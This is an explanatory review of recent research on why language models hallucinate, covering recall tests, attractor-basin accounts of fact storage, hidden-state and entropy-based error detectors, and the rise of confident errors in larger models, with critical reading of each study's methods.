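Sometimes a model gets a question wrong even though it can recall the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-asked questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, the instructions and the settings for picking tokens without adding information. If any attempt gave the right answer, they counted the fact as accessible. They then repeated the test with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

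| Instructions | Correct at least once | Never correct, never uncertain | Never correct, uncertain at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With "I don't know" invited | 64% | 4% | 32% |

At least by this test, then, the model had the relevant knowledge when it made most of the errors. It failed to retrieve the fact or to choose it over a rival, as when GPT-J named Oslo as the capital of England after a misleading prompt. In these cases, a signal that the model knew the subject could have been right even though the answer was wrong.

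A single correct answer is a generous standard for calling a question recoverable. Ten wordings, three instructions and five settings make 150 combinations. If each were an independent guess with a 1% chance of being right, at least one would be correct 78% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the recoveries, however, because the attempts were far from independent, and half of the recoverable questions were answered correctly in at least 13% (Llama) or 17% (Gemma) of the wordings. An untried wording might also have recovered some of the remaining facts. The researchers selected and filtered the questions from two trivia datasets, so the percentages don't show how common each kind of error is in ordinary use.

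The second row also needs careful reading. The extra instruction gave each model more chances to answer correctly, so the share of recoverable errors could only stay the same or rise. A question moved to the last column if the model expressed uncertainty just once, even if it gave an unhedged wrong answer every other time. Still, the models could express doubt about most of the facts they could not recall when invited to, so the absence of doubt in their earlier answers was at least partly a failure to report ignorance.

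The remaining 4% were questions on which a model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt, even when invited to. Kim and colleagues tested seven published methods that use signs of uncertainty to detect hallucinations, and on average the methods missed half of these errors. Methods based only on the model's wording did worst, since the wording contained no sign of doubt, while methods that used its internal states did better.

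## Asking for the code of an entity never trained

If an error sometimes shows in the hidden states but not in the wording, the model must lose information between the two. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (2026), Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete propose that a hidden state converges on a region belonging to a fact if the model has learned it, and drifts if it hasn't. In their account, the output layer turns either state into a confident answer. They tested this on made-up codes, so they knew exactly which facts the model had been taught.

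They named 1,600 entities E000000 to E001599 and gave each a random five-digit code. They then used LoRA adapters to teach the codes to Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. One adapter changed the queries and keys of the attention layers, another the values, a third the MLP layers, and a fourth all of these. Every adapter learned the codes, but the MLP adapter needed about a quarter as many training steps as the one for queries and keys. This fits the view that MLP layers store facts most readily, although the MLP adapter also has more weights to adjust.

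### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state that a changing system returns to after a small push, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the bowl is its basin. The stored memories in Hopfield's network are attractors.

Liang and colleagues apply this idea to transformers by treating each layer as one step of the motion. They claim that different prompts about the same entity end in nearly the same final hidden state. The analogy is loose, because Hopfield's network repeats the same update until nothing changes, while this model passes each token once through 36 different layers.

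To measure the width of the basins, the researchers added random noise to the input embeddings. They report the noise per entry, and each embedding has 2,048 entries, so the length of the whole noise vector is about 45 times the reported figure. When the noise was about 23% as long as an embedding, an adapter trained on many wordings made no errors and one trained on a single wording erred 4% of the time. At 45% of the embedding's length, the error rates were about 6% and 91%. At about 90% of the length, even the adapter trained on many wordings was nearly always wrong.

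Stored codes therefore survive moderate disturbance, as they would in a basin. But the toy outer-product memory would also pass this test, even though nothing in it settles, because its answer stays correct until the noise is large enough to rank another answer first.

### One wording or fifty-three

The first set of adapters were trained on a single wording for every entity, "Q: What is E000836's code? A:". They recalled the codes perfectly in that wording and never in three others, including one that consisted only of the entity's name. The last column of the table shows how often the reply contained the right code when the prompt supplied it for an entity outside the training data. Without an adapter, the model copied the code from the prompt more than 99% of the time.

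| Part changed by the adapter | Training steps needed | Recall in trained wording | Recall in three other wordings | Supplied code copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries and keys | 30,620 | 100% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Attention values | 17,240 | 100% | 0% | 92.0% |
| MLP layers | 8,260 | 100% | 0% | 39.0% |
| All of these | 7,880 | 100% | 0% | 30.0% |

The MLP adapter often copied four digits correctly and got the fifth wrong. Given the code 16863, the adapter that changed everything wrote "1686" and then "Fourth Street", as though the digits were the start of an address.

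The researchers then trained an MLP adapter on 53 wordings, some of which included irrelevant remarks about the weather or Alice's car. It recalled the codes perfectly, even in wordings it had never seen. But when the prompt supplied the code of an untrained entity, the model got none of 50 questions right. The training always required the model to answer from its weights, so it may have learned to ignore the prompt. Including some examples of copying from the prompt might have prevented this. As trained, the adapter would not work in a system that retrieves facts and puts them in the prompt.

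Allen-Zhu and Li had found that varied wording matters in ordinary training too. They trained models from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half. When each biography appeared in only one version, the models could recite it but might answer none of the test questions, no matter how the researchers fine-tuned them. Rewriting the biographies or shuffling their sentences made the facts much easier to extract.

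They explain this by where the model stores a fact. When the model was trained on varied text, a nearly linear classifier could find a person's attributes in the hidden states at the name. Without that variety, the attributes were spread over the other words of the biography. In terms of an outer-product memory, the key included the surrounding words as well as the name, so a question worded differently didn't match it.

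Training on varied text about some people also made facts about other people easier to extract, even though the training data had only one version of the text about each of those others. This is hard to explain if varied wording only widens the range of prompts that retrieve each individual fact. The model seems to learn a general way of attaching facts to names.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues report a related weakness in open models, whose recall of a fact can change when the context changes but the meaning does not. Liang and colleagues tested direct conflict by writing prompts that gave an entity a different code from the one in training. The adapters trained on a single wording never produced the trained code. The model trained on 53 wordings scored 32%, apparently with the trained code counted as correct, and its entropy remained low.

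### Inventing a code

The model with the MLP adapter gives a code when asked about E002003, an entity outside the training data. In the examples from single-wording training, it gave 95991 for both E002003 and E002004. The researchers had assigned codes to both entities but left those codes out of the training data, so the model could not have learned them.

Replies like these contain no hedging, but their token probabilities vary more. For 100 untrained entities, about 13% of the answers had almost zero entropy at the first digit, like genuine recall. The average entropy was 0.38 nats (0.55 bits), compared with practically zero for trained entities. If the model splits its probability between two digits, that average means the more likely digit gets about 87%.

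In a separate test of 60 untrained entities, Liang and colleagues classed 31 as captured by a stored basin and 29 as wandering. The captured entities had lower entropy than the wandering ones (0.16 against 0.44 nats). Some confident errors may therefore come from interference, in which an unfamiliar name leads to a state associated with a familiar one. For example, the state for E002050 moved towards the region for E001050, whose name differs by one digit.

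But this conflicts with the paper's description of hallucination as "basin absence", which would apply only to the other 29. An appendix instead reports that only 9 of 100 untrained entities moved towards a stored basin. Even these were about 120 units from the nearest centre at the first digit, compared with 22 for genuine recall. The researchers suggest that later digits would bring them closer.

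The codes invented for untrained entities are further evidence that proximity explains only part of the problem. With single-wording training, 26.5% of the MLP adapter's answers about these entities matched a trained entity's code, although trained codes made up only 1.8% of all five-digit numbers. For a larger adapter that changed every part of the model, 80.5% of answers matched. But only about 16% of the matched codes belonged to the entity whose region was nearest.

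The researchers attribute most of the matches to a bias towards trained outputs, which could work much like recitation. Only about two of the 1,600 codes begin with any particular three digits, so once the model has produced three digits, it may complete a code it has learned, whichever entity the question names. It would then give a code it learned for a different entity, even if the name in the question resembled none of the names it had stored.

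### Distance to the nearest stored fact

To detect errors, Liang and colleagues compute a centre mᵢ for each stored fact by averaging the final hidden states from several prompts about it. The margin of a new question x is the distance from its hidden state h(x) to the nearest centre:

δ(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − mᵢ‖.

A small margin means the state is close to a stored fact, so here a larger margin is a warning. The margin is calculated just before the model produces the first digit. The table shows the averages for the adapter trained on 53 wordings.

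| Question | Number | Correct | Entropy, nats | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entity | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
| Trained entity, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| Trained entity, conflicting code in prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
| Untrained entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |
| Untrained entity, code in prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 |

They compared margin and entropy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over all 450 questions, margin scored 0.993 and entropy 0.968.

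The difference looks much larger when the detector must catch every error about an untrained entity. An entropy cut-off strict enough to do this would also reject 99.5% of correct answers about trained entities, while a margin cut-off would reject none. But this comparison depends on the single most confident error. On the same questions, entropy has an AUROC of 0.981, so it is a good detector with a few serious failures.

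The test is also easier than it seems. All the trained names begin with E000 or E001, while the untrained names in the paper's examples begin with E002 or E003, so one digit is enough to tell them apart. A developer who has a centre for every trained entity must also have a list of their names, and could check a question against that list without looking at any hidden states. To avoid storing the centres, the researchers trained a small network to estimate the margin. It could catch every error while keeping 58.5% of the correct answers, but training it still required the centres.

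The model can recall the codes without well-separated regions, so successful recall doesn't imply a geometry that shows which facts are missing. With single-wording training, the MLP adapter recalled all 1,600 codes in that wording, but its margin detected missing facts with an AUROC of only 0.434, compared with 0.948 when there were 25 entities.

### A perfect score on ordinary questions

Liang and colleagues also tested the original model, without an adapter, on 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The margin separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 compared with 0.622 for entropy. They conclude that the geometry is a general feature of how pretrained models store facts.

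The result is much weaker than it looks from the number, because they built the centres from the 149 questions that the model had answered correctly. Each correct answer was therefore close to its own centre, while the wrong answers had no centre of their own.

A calculation with random vectors, not from the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose every prompt gave an unrelated random vector of length one in 2,048 dimensions, so the hidden states contained no information about any fact. Each centre is the average of three vectors. If the tested prompt is one of the three, its distance from the centre is about √(2/3) = 0.82. For a wrong answer, the distance from any centre is about √(4/3) = 1.15. Distances vary very little in so many dimensions, so the margin would again have an AUROC of 1.000. Even if the tested prompt were left out of the average, the country's name would tend to keep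 the prompt near its own centre.

When the researchers used centres from capitals alone, the margin scored 0.171 on languages and 0.528 on continents. An ordinary linear classifier on the hidden states of the 196 questions scored 0.809, which is still better than entropy and probably a fairer estimate of how much information those states contain about correctness.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has the same problem. The model got 59 of 817 questions right, and the researchers built the centres from those 59. The margin scored 0.858 and entropy 0.656, but the margin fell to 0.476, about chance, with centres from capitals. The count of 59 may be too low, because the scoring searched each reply for the wording of a listed answer and could miss a correct paraphrase.

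In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a centre for each fact. They gave 11 models questions paired with right or wrong answers, then averaged the hidden states separately for the right and wrong answers. To judge a new answer, they checked which average its hidden state was closer to. This worked about as well as trained linear classifiers, which scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on TruthfulQA questions kept out of their training.

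The useful signal occupied two to eight dimensions, and including more made detection worse. Methods based on the model's output did much worse than those based on hidden states on misconceptions, but equally well on standard questions. A classifier trained on one dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets at once raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. Hidden states can therefore contain a compact signal of correctness that doesn't work for every kind of question.

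Measuring distance to stored facts has another limit, because the stored facts may be false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its weights, and that the states for errors driven by learned associations overlap with those for correct recall. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would presumably have a small margin when asked where the tower is. The known-entity directions in Gemma have a similar limit, because a model can recognize a name and still give a false answer about it.

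### Basins that hold no fact

Liang and colleagues treat a large margin as a sign that the hidden state is outside all basins. But the hidden state could also be in a basin that belongs to no stored fact. In an energy-based memory, each state has an energy value, and the system moves to lower-energy states until it reaches a local minimum. Hopfield's network is an early example, and some of its minima were states that nobody had stored.

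Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, describe a newer kind that can recall every stored pattern exactly and still have extra minima. In a small version with one dimension and two memories, at 0 and 1, let

s(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x²) + max(0, 1 − 2(x − 1)²).

The energy falls as s rises, so each peak of s is an attractor. At the two memories, s is 1. At x = 0.3 it is 0.84, but at x = 0.5 each term contributes 0.5, so s is 1 again. A query at 0.4 therefore settles at 0.5, where the energy is the same as at a real memory. The system is at rest there, even though the margin is 0.5, the largest possible between the two memories.

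Not every energy-based memory behaves this way. Hoover and colleagues show that a common version, whose update resembles attention, can't have extra minima if it stores all its patterns exactly. Nobody has shown that language models contain spurious minima like those in the example, but they might, so a large margin doesn't prove that the state is wandering.

Two other papers describe hallucinations themselves as basins. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define the centre of such a basin as the average hidden state for prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello". In their account, a state that gets too close to the centre loses the details of the question. They found that correct and false answers were more clearly separated on short factual questions than on summaries or common misconceptions, where the two often overlapped.

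In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for basins by sampling 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. Akarlar then copied a hidden state from one run into another at a single layer. At the most effective layers, a state from a false run made a correct run go wrong in 87.5% of 24 trials, while a state from a correct run repaired a false run in only 33.3%.

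Akarlar concludes that false answers occupy stable basins that are easy to enter and hard to leave. A simpler explanation is that these prompts usually led to false answers anyway. When Akarlar sampled them again without copying any state, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. Almost any disturbance might then appear to push a run into a false basin. The control experiments did not check this, because they tested only the repair of false runs.

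### Before the output layer

Liang and colleagues attribute confident inventions to the output layer because it favours one token even when the hidden state is far from every stored fact. But before they added the adapters, the model declined to give codes for unknown entities, and they kept the output layer unchanged. That layer can therefore produce refusals when it receives suitable hidden states. Training the adapters to produce codes changed those states, so the inventions seem to come at least partly from a learned tendency to answer.

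How well this explanation holds depends on whether the training data included refusals, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to one passage, the 53-wording data contained no refusals, but according to another, it included 1,000 examples of unknown entities with refusals. If the second is correct, refusals made up less than 1% of the examples, too few to stop the model from inventing codes.

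The hidden states also lose some of the information before they reach the output layer. In a version of the experiment with another adapter, the margin separated trained from untrained entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30 of 36, but its AUROC had fallen to 0.725 by the last layer. The distances to stored facts seem to become less informative as the final layers prepare the state for predicting a token.

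### Surer errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues tested whether confident errors become more common as models grow. They asked 12 models, with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, 1,500 questions each from two trivia datasets. They counted an error as confident if its output entropy was below 0.1 nats, which with two possible tokens means that one has a probability of at least 98%. The table gives some of the TriviaQA results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

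| Model | Wrong answers | Confident share of wrong answers | Confident errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 0.36 billion | 78% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 82% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 59% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 60% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 30% | 20.2% | 6.1% |
| Falcon3, 10 billion | 38% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 32% | 21.2% | 6.8% |

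Larger models in the Qwen family made fewer errors overall but made confident errors more often. On the second dataset, the largest model gave a confident wrong answer to about 18% of all questions. But size is not the only influence, since Mistral made confident errors more than twice as often as the larger Falcon3 model.

The researchers summarize the trend with the formula

C = exp(−c/Δ̄),

where C is the confident share of wrong answers, Δ̄ is the average gap between the two highest logits on those answers, and c is about 5.9. To derive it, they note that entropy falls below 0.1 once the gap exceeds a cut-off, which is about 5 in typical cases. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, the share above the cut-off is exp(−cut-off/Δ̄). For the largest Qwen model on TriviaQA, the average gap is 3.01 and the measured cut-off 4.75, which gives 21%, close to the observed share.

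The formula fits well, but it only converts one measure of confidence on wrong answers into another and doesn't explain why the gap is wider in larger models. Liang and colleagues propose that training keeps widening the gap and that the output layer applies it to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Alternatively, larger models may have eliminated many errors caused by missing facts, leaving a higher proportion caused by false associations. Some of the remaining "errors" may also be valid answers that the datasets don't list. Larger models may also be more consistent in how they begin an answer, which lowers entropy whether or not they know the fact.

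Hidden states retained some information about the confident errors. In a related test of 17 models on TriviaQA, a linear classifier trained on less confident answers reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the confident ones, compared with 0.54 for entropy. The classifier worked without a centre for every fact.
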